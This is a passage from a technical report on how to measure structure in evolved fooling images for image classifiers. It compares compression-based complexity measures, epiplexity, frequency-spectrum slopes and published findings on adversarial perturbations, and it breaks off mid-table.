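Even the best of these can miss much of a CPPN's regularity. Kumar and colleagues examined the network that draws the Picbreeder skull and found that its nodes compute only 24 distinct patterns. If each of 24 nodes took input from every earlier node and from the network's four inputs (x, y, the distance from the centre and a constant), the network would have 372 weights, or about 1.5 kB at four bytes each. The picture at 256 × 256 holds 196,608 bytes, so a PNG file would need to use only 0.06 bits per dimension to match the network. Smooth shading makes this hard, because rounding to 256 levels leaves prediction errors that switch between neighbouring values. If they switched irregularly over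 the whole picture, at about one bit each, the file would be 24.6 kB, 16 times the size of the network. This ratio increases with resolution because only the file grows.

Strictly speaking, even computer-generated static has a low K. A pseudorandom generator expanded a seed of a few bytes into all 150,528 values, so a short program can reproduce them. No practical compressor will find that program, which is useful because a viewer couldn't detect any regularity in the static either. Compressors also fail to find the short programs behind the speckle that some CPPNs draw, so a value near 8 bits per dimension doesn't prove that the encoding was direct.

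Compressors do badly on short inputs, so very small pictures need another method. Zenil and colleagues used the fact that a randomly chosen program is relatively likely to produce an output that has a short program. They ran about 2.8 trillion tiny programs, counted how often each output appeared, and estimated its K as −log₂ of its frequency. *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012) ranks 3 × 3 black-and-white patches this way. One can score a larger picture by adding up the scores of its patches, but a digit exploit with 256 grey levels would first have to be converted to black and white, which discards most of it.

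### Small because orderly or small because empty

SPOOF images show how misleading a small file can be. On ViT-B/16, Gupta and colleagues changed a median of 3.62% of the pixels of a black canvas. The shortest description of such a picture follows from a few assumptions:

- The canvas has 224 × 224 = 50,176 pixels and three channels, which makes 150,528 bytes at one byte per value.
- The search changed 1,816 pixels (3.62%), each in one channel.
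- The positions, channels and values are random, and the values use all 256 levels equally.

Specifying 1,816 pixels out of 50,176 takes about 11,260 bits, which is log₂ of the number of ways to choose them. The channels take 1,816 × log₂ 3 = 2,878 bits and the values take 1,816 × 8 = 14,528 bits. The total is about 28,670 bits, or 3.6 kB, which is 2.4% of the raw size even though the dots have no pattern.

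The same calculation for the other classifiers, including a LeNet that SPOOF brought to 99.68% confidence on 28 × 28 grey digits, gives:

| Classifier | Pixels changed | Shortest description | Share of raw size | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.25% | 1.4 kB | 0.9% | 0.07 |
| AlexNet | 2.35% | 2.4 kB | 1.6% | 0.13 |
| ViT-B/16 | 3.62% | 3.6 kB | 2.4% | 0.19 |
| LeNet (digits) | 21.08% | 0.24 kB | 30% | 2.4 |

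All four rows describe random dots on black, but their bits per dimension differ by a factor of more than 30. The measure here mostly reflects how much of the canvas is empty.

The estimate is not very sensitive to its assumptions. If every changed pixel had new values in all three channels, the ViT-B/16 picture would need 6.9 kB, or 4.6% of the raw size. This is unlikely, because SPOOF changes one channel at a time and only about 33 of 1,816 random updates would hit a pixel that had already changed. A plain list that uses 26 bits for each dot (16 for the position, 2 for the channel and 8 for the value) would take 5.9 kB, or 3.9%. If the search kept only values from the brightest quarter of the range, the description would shrink by 0.45 kB. The assumption that values can be stored as bytes does need a check, because SPOOF draws real numbers between 0 and 1 and storing them as bytes rounds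 them. The classifier should therefore score the rounded picture again.

A real PNG file would probably be larger than these figures, because when PNG predicts each value from its left neighbour, a lone dot causes two errors, one at the dot and one just after it. But the file would still be far smaller than a PNG of static. *Image Characterization and Classification by Physical Complexity* (2010) shows this effect in a controlled test. PNG files of random images shrank steadily as uniform areas replaced parts of the images, even though the remaining noise was as random as before.

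Shuffling a picture's pixels and compressing it again shows whether the picture compresses well because its pixels form a pattern or because it is mostly empty. Shuffling keeps the colours and their amounts but destroys the arrangement, so the ratio of the original compressed size to the shuffled compressed size depends only on arrangement. The ratio is far below 1 for a picture with broad CPPN bands, and about 1 for randomly scattered dots and for the faint two-shade static in the earlier AUROC example. A ratio clearly below 1 for a SPOOF image would mean that the classifier had responded more strongly to dots in certain places. However, the test can't detect patterns that the compressor misses, and a CPPN's speckle would also score about 1.

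### Two-part descriptions and sophistication

K itself is highest for pure noise, which is the opposite of what most people mean by structure. A two-part description deals with this by splitting the bits into a model, which states the regularities, and the details that the model leaves open. The total length is

L(x) = K(m) + l(x given m)

where K(m) is the length of the model and the second term is the number of bits needed to pick out x once the model is known. The best description has the smallest total.

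| Picture | Model | Length of model | Length of details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black canvas | every value is 0 | a few bytes | 0 |
| Static | every value is random | a few bytes | 150,528 bytes |
| SPOOF image | black with 1,816 random dots | a few bytes | 3.6 kB |
| CPPN picture | the network | up to about 1.5 kB | 0 |

Sophistication is the length of the model alone. In the version that Finzi and colleagues quote, a model is a set S of pictures, and the sophistication of x is the smallest K(S) for which x is a typical member of S. A member x is typical if K(x | S) > log₂|S| − c, where c is a small constant. This means that specifying x given S takes almost as many bits as specifying a randomly chosen member. The first three pictures in the table all have low sophistication, as they should.

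The CPPN picture also has low sophistication. Aaronson and colleagues show that the output of any short program with random choices is almost certain to be unsophisticated, because the set of the program's likely outputs already serves as a model. "Start with a simple CPPN, mutate it 100 times at random and draw the result" is a short program, so the sophistication of unselected CPPN pictures is as low as that of static. The network in the last row of the table is a valid model, but a smaller one treats the random weights as details. The program for an evolved exploit also has to include the classifier, but if the classifier doesn't count toward the program's length, the same argument applies. Exact sophistication would therefore fail to separate structured exploits from noise-like ones unless it came with a limit on computing time.

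Sophistication is also very hard to estimate. Any shorter file improves an estimate of K, but estimating sophistication requires a search over models and, for each model, a search over ways to specify the picture. Elmoznino, Kasetty and colleagues (2026) add in *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure* that it is generally impossible to rule out that an untried model would give a shorter total. A slight increase in the allowance c can also reduce sophistication from nearly the length of the whole picture to almost nothing.

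Practical versions restrict which models are allowed. Aaronson and colleagues tried an algorithm that builds a codebook of recurring symbols and counts the codebook as structure, but it gave noisy results with no clear trend on their two-dimensional data. *Critical Data Compression* splits a picture by bit depth, treating the leading bits of every colour value as structure and the rest as noise. This makes sense for photographs, where camera noise is in the last few bits. In static, the leading bits are as random as the others, so keeping three per colour value would count 56 kB of noise as structure.

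### Logical depth

Charles Bennett proposed measuring a program's running time instead of its length. The logical depth of x is the running time of the fastest program that outputs x and is at most d bits longer than the shortest one. A blank canvas is shallow because a trivial loop prints it, and true noise is shallow because the shortest program simply copies out a stored list. A deep object has a short description, but computing the object from that description takes a long time.

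Logical depth is usually approximated by the time it takes to decompress a file. In the 2010 experiment with mixtures of uniform areas and noise, PNG decompression times stayed statistically the same while file sizes fell, as one would hope, since both ingredients are shallow. The measure is much less useful for CPPNs, because drawing a CPPN picture takes one quick pass through the network for each pixel, whether the result is a skull or a set of stripes. Aaronson and colleagues make the same objection more generally, noting that short, fast programs can produce visually complex patterns.

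Given the classifier, a short program can reproduce a SPOOF image by rerunning the search from the same seed. The program is probably well under 3.6 kB, but it has to query the classifier 50,000 times. An equally short program can use a pseudorandom generator to scatter the same number of arbitrary dots almost instantly. The selected dots therefore probably have much greater logical depth, relative to the classifier, than the random ones. File size does not measure this difference, and no decompressor would reveal it. Finding the slow program requires knowing how the image was made.

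### Compressing a blurred copy

Aaronson and colleagues settled on a simpler measure, apparent complexity, which is the compressed size of a picture after it has been smoothed. Smoothing averages out random fluctuations, so noise becomes flat grey and compresses to almost nothing. A picture that was flat to begin with also compresses to almost nothing, so only pictures with large-scale variation score high.

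They tested this on a simulated cup of coffee. The cup is a square grid with cream (1) in the top half and coffee (0) in the bottom half. At each step, the simulation picks a pair of adjacent cells with different contents and swaps them. To measure the state of the cup:

1. Replace each cell by the average over a square of cells centred on it.
2. Sort the averages into three bins: mostly coffee, mixed and mostly cream.
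3. Compress the binned grid with gzip. The file size is the estimated complexity.
4. Compress the original grid as well. That file size is the estimated entropy, or disorder.

As the liquids mixed, the entropy kept rising, while the complexity rose and then fell. Other compression programs gave similar curves. Peak complexity grew in proportion to the grid's side length, and peak entropy grew in proportion to its area.

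Part of this pattern was an artifact of the binning. In a second version of the simulation, each cream particle wandered independently of the others, and several could share a cell. Its complexity also rose and fell, even though its smoothed state provably always has a short description, because the expected amount of cream in each row follows from the grid size and elapsed time. Where a smooth gradient crosses the border between two bins, tiny fluctuations push cells to one side or the other, and gzip has to encode the resulting ragged line. Aaronson and colleagues switched to seven bins and moved any cell within one bin of its row's majority value to that value. This flattened the curve for the wandering particles but preserved the rise and fall for the swapping ones.

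Static from a direct encoding can cause the same artifact. If red, green and blue are uniformly random, each channel averages 0.5, well inside the middle of three equal bins. After averaging over 5 × 5 squares, only about 0.4% of the values fall outside that bin. Nguyen and colleagues started from random hue, saturation and brightness, for which each channel averages 0.375, close to the bin's lower border at 0.333. With the same smoothing, about 22% of the values fall into the lower bin, and gzip would encode a blotchy pattern produced by chance. Averaging over 15 × 15 squares reduces this to about 1%. The row-by-row correction assumes horizontal layers, so it would damage the vertical bands in many CPPN pictures.

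With a suitable square size, the measure is near zero for blank canvases, static and SPOOF images, and well above zero for broad CPPN patterns. It misses fine patterns, because a checkerboard with one-pixel squares also blurs to grey. It is worth computing at several square sizes and on unselected controls.

### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues return to two-part descriptions and add a limit on computing time. Let X be a random source of data and consider only programs P that can assign probabilities to its outputs within T steps. The best program P* minimises

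|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the program's length and the second term is the average number of bits needed to encode the data with its help. The epiplexity S_T(X) is the length of P*, and the time-bounded entropy H_T(X) is the second term for P*. Epiplexity measures the structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract, and the entropy measures what still looks random to that observer.

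The time limit makes pseudorandom static count as random. With unlimited time, a program could find the seed and describe the static in a few bytes. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for an observer limited to polynomial time, the output of a secure pseudorandom generator has nearly maximal entropy and almost no epiplexity.

To estimate epiplexity, they train a neural network on the data and record its loss, the number of bits it needs to encode each new batch before training on it. The simpler of their two methods adds up the excess over the final network's loss:

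|P| ≈ Σ (log₂ 1/Pᵢ(Zᵢ) − log₂ 1/P_M(Zᵢ))

where Zᵢ is the i-th batch, Pᵢ is the network just before it trains on that batch, and P_M is the final network. This is roughly the area between the loss curve and its final level. Invented numbers show how it works. Three networks each train on eight batches of 1,000 values, and the losses are in bits per value.

| Collection | Loss on successive batches | Excess over final loss |
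|---|---|---|
| Static | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 0 bits |
| Black canvases | 8, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 8,000 bits |
| Varied patterns | 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 2 | 21,000 bits |

The figure for black canvases is too high, since the true model is only a few bytes long. It reflects the bits needed to encode the first batch, which the untrained network could not predict. Any network that learns slowly inflates the estimate in this way, so the result depends on choosing the network size and training settings well. The method is also not rigorous, because it subtracts one upper bound from another. A more rigorous method trains a student network on samples from a teacher network and uses the accumulated difference between their predictions as the estimate, but it takes 2 to 10 times as long. The simpler method's estimates were typically several times larger, but the two methods mostly ranked similar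 datasets in the same order.

An experiment with cellular automata shows that the measure can separate trivial, random and structured data. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of black and white cells in which a fixed rule updates each cell from its own state and the states of its two neighbours. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict the state of a 64-cell row after 48 updates. Rule 15 produces periodic behaviour, which the model learned almost at once, so both entropy and epiplexity were low. With rule 30 the loss never fell, so entropy was maximal and there was no epiplexity. Rule 54 produces patterns that a model can partly predict, so the loss fell slowly and epiplexity was high. The three rules are equally short, so the length of the generating program would not have distinguished them.

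The definition applies to a source of data, and in practice X is a whole dataset, so it suits a collection of exploits better than a single one. One 224 × 224 picture gives a network only 150,528 values to learn from, and a feature that occurs once could be a regularity or an accident. The 1,000 champions of a MAP-Elites run contain about 150 million values, on the same scale as the 100 million tokens in each automaton dataset. Epiplexity usually grows with the amount of data, so a fair comparison needs equally large collections of exploits and unselected controls, and the same network for both. Near-identical champions should be removed first, because a network that sees one picture of static many times can memorize it, and the collection will then appear structured even though no picture in it is.

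The absolute amount of structured information is also more informative than its share of the total. Even for CIFAR-5M, a large set of small pictures of objects, more than 99% of the information was random to the models that Finzi and colleagues trained. Epiplexity is poorly suited to scoring candidates during a search, because every estimate requires a training run. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) similarly notes that, for gradient-based training, neither estimation method naturally gives a signal for each batch that takes little compute.

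### Structure scores for a single picture

Elmoznino and colleagues adapted the learning-curve idea to single images. They train a small network to predict the colour at each coordinate, using a random half of the pixels, and choose the version that does best on the other half. If it predicts no better than a fixed distribution of colours, they discard it and treat the image as having no spatial structure. Otherwise they use the accumulated excess loss to estimate the length of the model. Testing on held-out pixels helps avoid choosing a network that has memorised noise, which makes the method promising for exploits.

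A picture can still score high without looking coherent. When Elmoznino and colleagues evolved CPPN images for this structure score alone, the search often packed many bands of different colours into one picture. Each band gives the network something more to learn, but the bands are unrelated. Search can therefore exploit a structure score in the same way as it exploits a classifier's confidence.

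As a remedy, they propose measuring K(m_whole | m_parts), the extra length needed to describe the best model of the whole once the best models of its parts are known. For images, they fit separate networks to four quadrants and measure how much retraining the four need to jointly reproduce the predictions of a network fitted to the whole, repeating this at three scales. Noise scores low because there is nothing to model, and unrelated bands score low because joining them reveals nothing new. A grid of identical buttons, like the one AlexNet labelled a remote control, should score low at the largest scale because each quadrant already contains the full pattern.

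Pictures evolved for this second score looked more unified, with recurring shapes and a common palette. The evidence is three runs for each score and the researchers' own inspection of the images. The method also favors CPPN patterns, because coordinate networks were used both to draw the pictures and to measure them. It would probably count fur or gravel in a photograph mostly as noise.

### The same picture from two different networks

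All of these measures use only the finished picture as input, but different networks can produce the same picture. Kumar and colleagues showed this with the Picbreeder skull. They kept the structure of its CPPN but rearranged it into regular layers, replaced the weights with random ones, and trained the network by gradient descent for 100,000 steps to reproduce the skull at 256 × 256. The resulting image looks identical to the original.

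The two networks have little in common internally. A CPPN's inputs are coordinates, so one can draw each node's activity as a picture. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate nodes correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained copy, the nodes show irregular patches, and symmetry appears only in the final output. Kumar and colleagues call the trained copy's structure a fractured entangled representation, meaning that the network stores one regularity in several disconnected pieces that interfere with one another.

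Changing one weight at a time makes the difference between the two networks visible in their pictures. In the evolved network, changing some weights opens the skull's mouth or makes it wink, and most changes keep the skull symmetric. In the trained copy, changes distort the picture without any clear meaning. Kumar and colleagues chose which examples to print, aiming to show both networks at their best, and released the full set. They found the same contrast in a butterfly and an apple from Picbreeder, but three pictures are a small sample, and they judged what counted as orderly largely by eye.

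The size of an evolved CPPN is only a loose upper bound on the complexity of its picture, because two networks that draw exactly the same picture share one value of K even if one is larger than necessary. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier work in which evolution towards a fixed target image produced larger networks than Picbreeder users had needed for the same picture, so exploits may well come from unnecessarily large networks too. Finding out whether an exploit's regularities are built into its generator requires keeping the CPPN and perturbing its weights.

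Output measures can still influence which generators a search finds. In the experiment by Elmoznino and colleagues, networks evolved for the whole-versus-parts score were about as large and as deep as those evolved for structure alone, but their nodes more often fed into several later nodes. This is a difference between averages over evolved populations, so it doesn't let us infer how a particular network is organised from its picture.

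## Measuring the frequency spectrum

A frequency spectrum shows how much of a picture's variation is in broad shapes and how much is in fine detail, whereas compressed size combines regularities of every scale in one number. The spectrum can be computed from a single exploit, without any training.

### From a picture to a slope

As in phase scrambling, the two-dimensional Fourier transform splits a picture into waves. For an N × N picture with brightness I(x, y), the coefficient of the wave with u cycles across and v cycles down is

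F(u, v) = Σ I(x, y) e^(−2πi(ux + vy)/N)

where the sum runs over all pixels. Each coefficient is a complex number. Its magnitude |F| is the wave's amplitude, its angle is the wave's phase, and |F|² is the power. The wave's frequency is k = √(u² + v²) cycles per image. In a 224 × 224 picture, the finest horizontal or vertical wave has 112 cycles, or two pixels per cycle.

de Souza (2026), in *PowerSpectR*, describes a typical procedure, written for pictures of galaxies:

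1. Subtract the mean brightness.
2. Multiply the picture by a Hann window, which fades it out towards the borders.
3. Take the Fourier transform and square the magnitudes.
4. Group the frequencies into rings of similar k and take the median power in each ring.
5. Plot log power against log k and fit a straight line.

Power is roughly proportional to k^β, where β is the slope, so a more negative slope means relatively less fine detail. A spiral galaxy had a slope of −1.78, and a smoother elliptical galaxy had a slope of −2.36.

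Most studies average the power in each ring instead of taking the median. De Souza chose the median because a few bright, compact sources affect it less. For CPPN exploits the mean is safer, because evenly spaced stripes put nearly all their power into one or two points of a ring and the median would ignore those points.

The window matters because the transform treats the picture as one tile in a repeating pattern. If a smooth gradient runs from dark on the left to bright on the right, its bright border meets the dark border of the next tile, and the spectrum is that of a picture with a hard edge. The edge's power lies along the horizontal axis and falls as 1/k². The other points in each ring are near zero, and their number grows in proportion to k, so the ring's mean power falls as 1/k³. Without a window, a featureless gradient would therefore have a slope of about −3, as some photographs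 do.

### Choices that change the slope

Redies, Bartho and colleagues (2025), in *A toolbox for calculating quantitative image properties in aesthetics research*, implemented three published methods, named here after the researchers who supplied the code:

| Method | Preparation | Spectrum | Frequencies left out of the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spehar | crop to a square | amplitude | statistical outliers |
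| Redies | pad to a square, resize to 1,024 pixels | power | below 10 and above 256 cycles |
| Mather | crop to a square, resize to 1,024 pixels | amplitude | lowest and highest quarter |

A power slope is twice the amplitude slope, which is easy to correct for, but the other differences are harder to correct. On 1,000 photographs, the rank correlations between the three methods were only 0.77 to 0.84. On artificial images with random phases, they were 0.98 to 1.00, probably because these images look much the same everywhere, so cropping hardly changes them.

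Resizing is a particular problem for exploits. A 224-pixel picture enlarged to 1,024 pixels has no real detail above 112 cycles per image, so about a quarter of the range from 10 to 256 cycles, on a logarithmic scale, would reflect the resizing software. *Sexual signaling pattern correlates with habitat pattern in visually ornamented fishes* used 10 to 110 cycles, which stays just below that limit, and sorted the frequencies into 20 bins so that the many high frequencies would not dominate the fit. But any range that starts at 10 cycles excludes the main pattern of many CPPN pictures. The worked example at the start of the report had two bright bands, so most of its power is at 2 cycles per image.

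Converting to greyscale can hide a pattern, because a CPPN may vary the hue while brightness stays nearly constant. The usual conversion also gives blue only about 11% of the weight. Computing a spectrum for each colour channel is safer.

A slope is also meaningless if the points do not lie near a line. *Fourier-CPPNs for Image Synthesis* (2019) describes CPPN images as overly smooth and lacking in fine detail, which suggests steep slopes. However, Nguyen and colleagues noted that many of their evolved images repeat one motif. A motif repeated eight times at even spacing across the image has its power at multiples of 8 cycles per image, so the spectrum is a row of spikes. To check the fit, Redies and colleagues also compute the mean squared deviation from the fitted line, which is generally low for natural images. Averaging over rings also loses the direction of any stripes, so it is worth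 looking at the full two-dimensional spectrum before fitting a line.

### Photographs, static and scattered dots

In photographs, power falls roughly as the inverse square of frequency. *On scale-invariant properties in natural images and their simulations* (2022) found a slope close to −2 in randomly chosen patches, and *Multiscale Relevance of Natural Images* (2023) found −2.0 ± 0.1 in fifteen patches of one savanna photograph. The slopes from Redies and colleagues vary more, from −1.6 to −3.0 when converted to power, with a peak at −2.4.

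From 4 to 64 cycles per image, frequency rises 16-fold, so power falls 256-fold (16²) with a slope of −2, 84-fold with a slope of −1.6, and 4,096-fold with a slope of −3.0. Slope can therefore easily separate photographs from static, but it can't identify an individual picture as a photograph with much confidence.

Static has a slope of 0. Suppose a picture has P pixels with independent values of variance σ². Expanding |F|² gives one term for each pair of pixels. Once the mean is subtracted, the terms for two different pixels average to zero, and the terms that pair a pixel with itself add up to Pσ² on average. This sum doesn't depend on u or v, so the expected power is the same at every frequency.

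A single picture's spectrum will scatter around this flat line. The ring at frequency k contains about πk independent values, each with a standard deviation about equal to its mean, so the standard error of the ring's average is about 28% at 4 cycles and 7% at 64. Averaging over 1,000 independently evolved pictures would reduce the error at 4 cycles to about 1%, enough to reveal faint correlations that selection introduced between neighbouring pixels.

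SPOOF images also have a flat expected spectrum, if their dots lie at random. In one colour channel, let dot j have value aⱼ and position (xⱼ, yⱼ) on a black canvas. Then

|F(u, v)|² = Σ aⱼ² + Σ aⱼaₗ e^(−2πi(u(xⱼ − xₗ) + v(yⱼ − yₗ))/N)

where the second sum runs over all pairs of different dots. Random positions make every phase angle equally likely, so at any frequency above zero the second sum averages to zero. What remains is Σ aⱼ², again without u or v.

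The typical ViT-B/16 image had 1,816 changed pixels, or about 605 per channel. If their values are uniform between 0 and 1, the average square is 1/3 and the expected power is about 202. Uniform static of the same size has an expected power of 50,176/12, or about 4,181. The two spectra have the same shape, but the SPOOF image's spectrum is at about a twentieth of the level. The SPOOF image also compresses to a few per cent of its raw size, while the static hardly compresses at all. A flat spectrum combined with a small file therefore indicates sparse dots or faint noise with few shades.

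Physicists call this flat spectrum shot noise. *Clustering and Runaway Merging in a Primordial Black Hole Dominated Universe* (2024) derives it for randomly placed black holes, and *X-Ray surface brightness and gas density fluctuations in the Coma cluster* (2011) finds an essentially flat spectrum for the random counting noise in X-ray images.

The derivation fails if the dots are not placed independently, so the spectrum is a useful test of SPOOF. Dots spaced apart from one another form blue noise, which has little power at low frequencies, as *A Comprehensive Theory and Variational Framework for Anti-aliasing Sampling Patterns* (2019) explains. Clustered dots raise the power at low frequencies. ViT-B/16 cuts its input into a 14 × 14 grid of patches, so if it responded mainly to dots at certain positions within a patch, the spectrum would have spikes at multiples of 14 cycles. Gupta and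 colleagues did not report spectra, so the slopes given here for evolved images are predictions that still need to be checked against real exploits.

### Same slope, no objects

Power depends only on the coefficients' magnitudes, and phase scrambling, described earlier as a way of making controls, changes only their angles. It therefore preserves the slope but destroys every object in the picture. *The Role of Visual and Semantic Properties* reports that scrambling pictures of faces, bottles and houses effectively removed any sign of the category.

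The phases of opposite frequencies must be negatives of each other, or the resulting image won't have real-valued pixels. Phases taken from a noise image have this symmetry automatically. *Efficient coding of natural images in the mouse visual cortex* used such phases and confirmed that mean brightness and contrast barely changed. *Top-down perceptual inference shaping the activity of early visual cortex* randomised the phases and kept the real part of the result. If opposite phases are independent, taking the real part multiplies the power at each frequency by a random factor between 0 and 1, so the spectrum's slope is preserved only on average.

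*Cortical Sensitivity to Visual Features in Natural Scenes* ran the reverse experiment, keeping the phases of small natural images and drawing each amplitude at random. The average power over the set was flat, as in static, yet the images largely kept their edges. *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities* (2017) tried a milder version, removing either the high frequencies or a random selection of frequencies from photographs, and found that people could still recognise the objects.

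So the slope is nearly useless for judging whether people see the named class in an exploit. An exploit with a slope of −2 may contain nothing recognisable, and a picture with an unusual spectrum may show a clear object. *Multiscale Relevance of Natural Images* adds that the spectrum is probably very sensitive to changes in the brightness scale that leave a picture looking the same.

### Are adversarial perturbations high-frequency?

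Most frequency studies of attacks on classifiers concern a different kind of input, a real photograph with a small change that makes a classifier mislabel it while people still see what it shows. This change is called an adversarial perturbation. Most of the altered picture's spectrum comes from the original photograph, so researchers usually transform the difference between the two.

Evolved exploits have no original image to subtract. SPOOF starts from a black canvas, so subtracting it leaves the image unchanged. With a direct encoding, the first and last generations are both static, and so is the difference between them. The findings below are therefore about which frequencies classifiers respond to, and are only indirect evidence of what evolved exploits look like.

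Researchers long assumed that perturbations were high-frequency, partly because blurring or JPEG compression stopped some early attacks. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019) tested this assumption on 299 × 299 ImageNet pictures in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*. They confined attacks to chosen frequencies with the discrete cosine transform, a close relative of the Fourier transform. One version kept only the lowest 128 × 128 frequencies, about 18% of the total.

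The low-frequency attack did far better than the unrestricted one against an adversarially trained model (one trained on perturbed pictures) with the top four defences of a 2017 competition placed in front of it. It also did better than attacks limited to the same number of high, middle or random frequencies, so its advantage came from the low frequencies themselves and not from having fewer values to search. The defended models were roughly as vulnerable to the low-frequency attack as undefended ones, so the defences had worked mainly against high-frequency changes.

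However, restricting the attack to low frequencies did not help against undefended models or on CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 pixels wide. The low-frequency changes were also visible at the competition's limit of 16 brightness levels out of 255.

*A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2021) argued that whether adversarial perturbations are high-frequency depends on the dataset. The researchers calculated which frequencies in a perturbation most affected a classifier's output, averaged over many images. These were mostly high frequencies for CIFAR-10 and low to middle ones for ImageNet. Networks trained with 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies masked out lost about 2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and about 35% on ImageNet. Much of the earlier evidence for high-frequency perturbations came from CIFAR-10, which helps explain the disagreement.

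A perturbation's frequency spectrum also depends on the model it targets. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness*, trained networks on low-pass filtered pictures. Perturbations against these networks were concentrated at lower frequencies than perturbations against ordinary networks trained on the same dataset. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, blurred adversarial pictures, then gradually restored the finer detail. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of convolutional networks rose to about 40%, then fell to zero as the middle and high frequencies returned. For transformers, the decline began at low and middle frequencies.

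Two papers from 2026 don't support the simple view that adversarial perturbations are high-frequency. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* found that an ordinary ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet depends less on high frequencies than its CIFAR-10 counterpart. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, attacks on vision-language models succeeded 79% of the time when restricted to low frequencies and 82% when restricted to high ones.

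Some of the disagreement comes from the unit of measurement. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) measures the change in amplitude as a percentage of the original amplitude. In a photograph whose power falls with frequency k as 1/k², amplitude falls as 1/k, so a perturbation with a flat spectrum causes a percentage change 16 times larger at 64 cycles than at 4. It would look high-frequency when measured in percentages, even though its absolute amplitude is the same at every frequency.

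The same caution applies to *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2024). The paper uses wavelets (short, localised waves) to split pictures into frequency bands, then measures the cosine similarity between the clean and attacked versions of each band. Similarity fell most in the high-frequency parts of low-frequency bands. But a band with little power loses similarity more easily, so this result doesn't show where the perturbation is strongest in absolute terms.

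How an attack represents its changes also affects their spectrum, much as an encoding does in evolution. *Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov et al., 2026) alters the compact code that Stable Diffusion's decoder turns into an image, rather than the image's pixels. The resulting changes to the image were predominantly low-frequency, partly because the decoder's output is smooth and partly because the method blurs the changes to the code every ten steps. Of the attacks made on a ResNet-50, 71.3% also fooled ViT-B/16, against 49.5% for the best competing method. The spectrum of an evolved exploit should therefore also be compared with the spectra of unselected changes made with the same encoding.

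### Low-frequency fooling images

*Generating adversarial examples in the harsh conditions* (Wujunde, 2019) examines frequency in images generated from scratch, targeting the class "starfish" in VGG19, a convolutional network. Plain gradient ascent on the network's confidence produced high-frequency noise. Wujunde attributes this to the gradient passing backwards through many convolution layers, each of which can add a grid-like artifact.

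Several other methods limited high frequencies. One rotated, scaled and shifted the image during optimisation so that fine patterns would not survive. Another optimised Fourier coefficients instead of pixels, and a third combined the two. Others used CPPNs, whose architecture imposes smoothness, and optimised them with either gradients or evolution. The table shows how often other classifiers also chose "starfish", based on 100 randomly selected images per method. The last column gives results for an online image-recognition service whose workings were secret.

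| Method | Four other networks | Clarifai.com |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted gradient ascent | 1–2% | 0% |
| Random transformations | 67–79% | 51% |
| Fourier coefficients | 72–83% | 62% |
| Both together | 78–83% | 67% |
| CPPN, trained with gradients | 91–96% | 86% |
| CPPN, evolved | 0–1% | 0% |

Wujunde concludes that low-frequency fooling images transfer better and speculates that they are closer to natural images. But the evolved CPPN images in the last row are also smooth and transferred no better than noise, so smoothness alone evidently isn't enough. Gradient-based search may find class features that a blind search misses. The result also conflicts with the 17% to 21% transfer between architectures that Nguyen and colleagues found for evolved CPPN images. Their images covered all 1,000 classes, so a difficult target class or a weaker evolutionary run could explain the difference.

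A steep spectrum therefore doesn't guarantee that an evolved exploit will transfer, and the high transfer rates of gradient-made images don't apply to evolved ones.

### Detecting generated images and matching their spectra

Exploits found by searching a trained generator are likely to have slopes much closer to those of photographs, so the broad slope won't identify them, but their highest frequencies might. In *Fourier Spectrum Discrepancies in Deep Network Generated Images*, Dzanic, Shah and Witherden (2019) compared real photographs with pictures from five generators. They averaged the amplitude in each ring and fitted a level and a rate of decay to the highest frequencies. A simple classifier then gave each picture the majority label of its five nearest training examples.

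The fitted range began at 543 cycles, three quarters of the distance from the centre of the spectrum to its corner. Horizontal and vertical waves stop at 512 cycles, so the fit used only diagonal ones. In this range, the amplitude of real 1,024-pixel photographs initially fell as about k⁻⁴, a power slope of −8. The slope is so far from the −2 measured at lower frequencies because the fit excluded horizontal and vertical waves. For most of the generators, the amplitude in this range was nearly flat.

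| Picture size | Uncompressed | JPEG, quality 85 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 pixels | 99.2% | 83.9% |
| 256 pixels | 88.8% | 87.4% |

Each figure is the share of pictures the classifier labelled correctly. Compression lowers accuracy because detection depends on fine detail, and small pictures have less of it from the start. The 256-pixel row is the better guide for exploits because most image classifiers take inputs of around 224 pixels.

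Dzanic and colleagues also showed how to defeat their own detector. They divided the fitted decay curve of a real photograph by that of a generated picture, then multiplied the generated picture's high-frequency coefficients by the ratio. They phased in the change smoothly so that the low frequencies stayed the same. The altered picture looked the same, but the classifier labeled it as real. Similar alterations worked on pictures from the other generators.

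One can also replace all of an exploit's amplitudes with those of a photograph while keeping the exploit's phases. Doing this to static produces a phase-scrambled photograph, a cloudy texture with a perfectly natural slope and no objects. The change would probably destroy the static's high score, so the evaluator has to score the matched picture again before it counts as an exploit. A search that rewards both a high score and a natural slope could avoid this problem by keeping only candidates that have both.

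## Measuring distance from real data

Static with the spectrum of a photograph is still far from every real photograph. Distance measures test for this by estimating how far an exploit lies outside the data manifold, the small region of input space that real data presumably occupy. The exact boundaries of that region are unknown, so in practice these measures compare the exploit with a sample of real pictures, and changing the rule for comparing two pictures can reverse the result.

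For example, we could compare two invented exploits with real data that consist of a single striped row of eight pixels. Pixel distance is the square root of the summed squared differences between pixels. Feature distance uses two features, average brightness and average change from one pixel to the next.

| Row | Pixels | Features | Pixel distance | Feature distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
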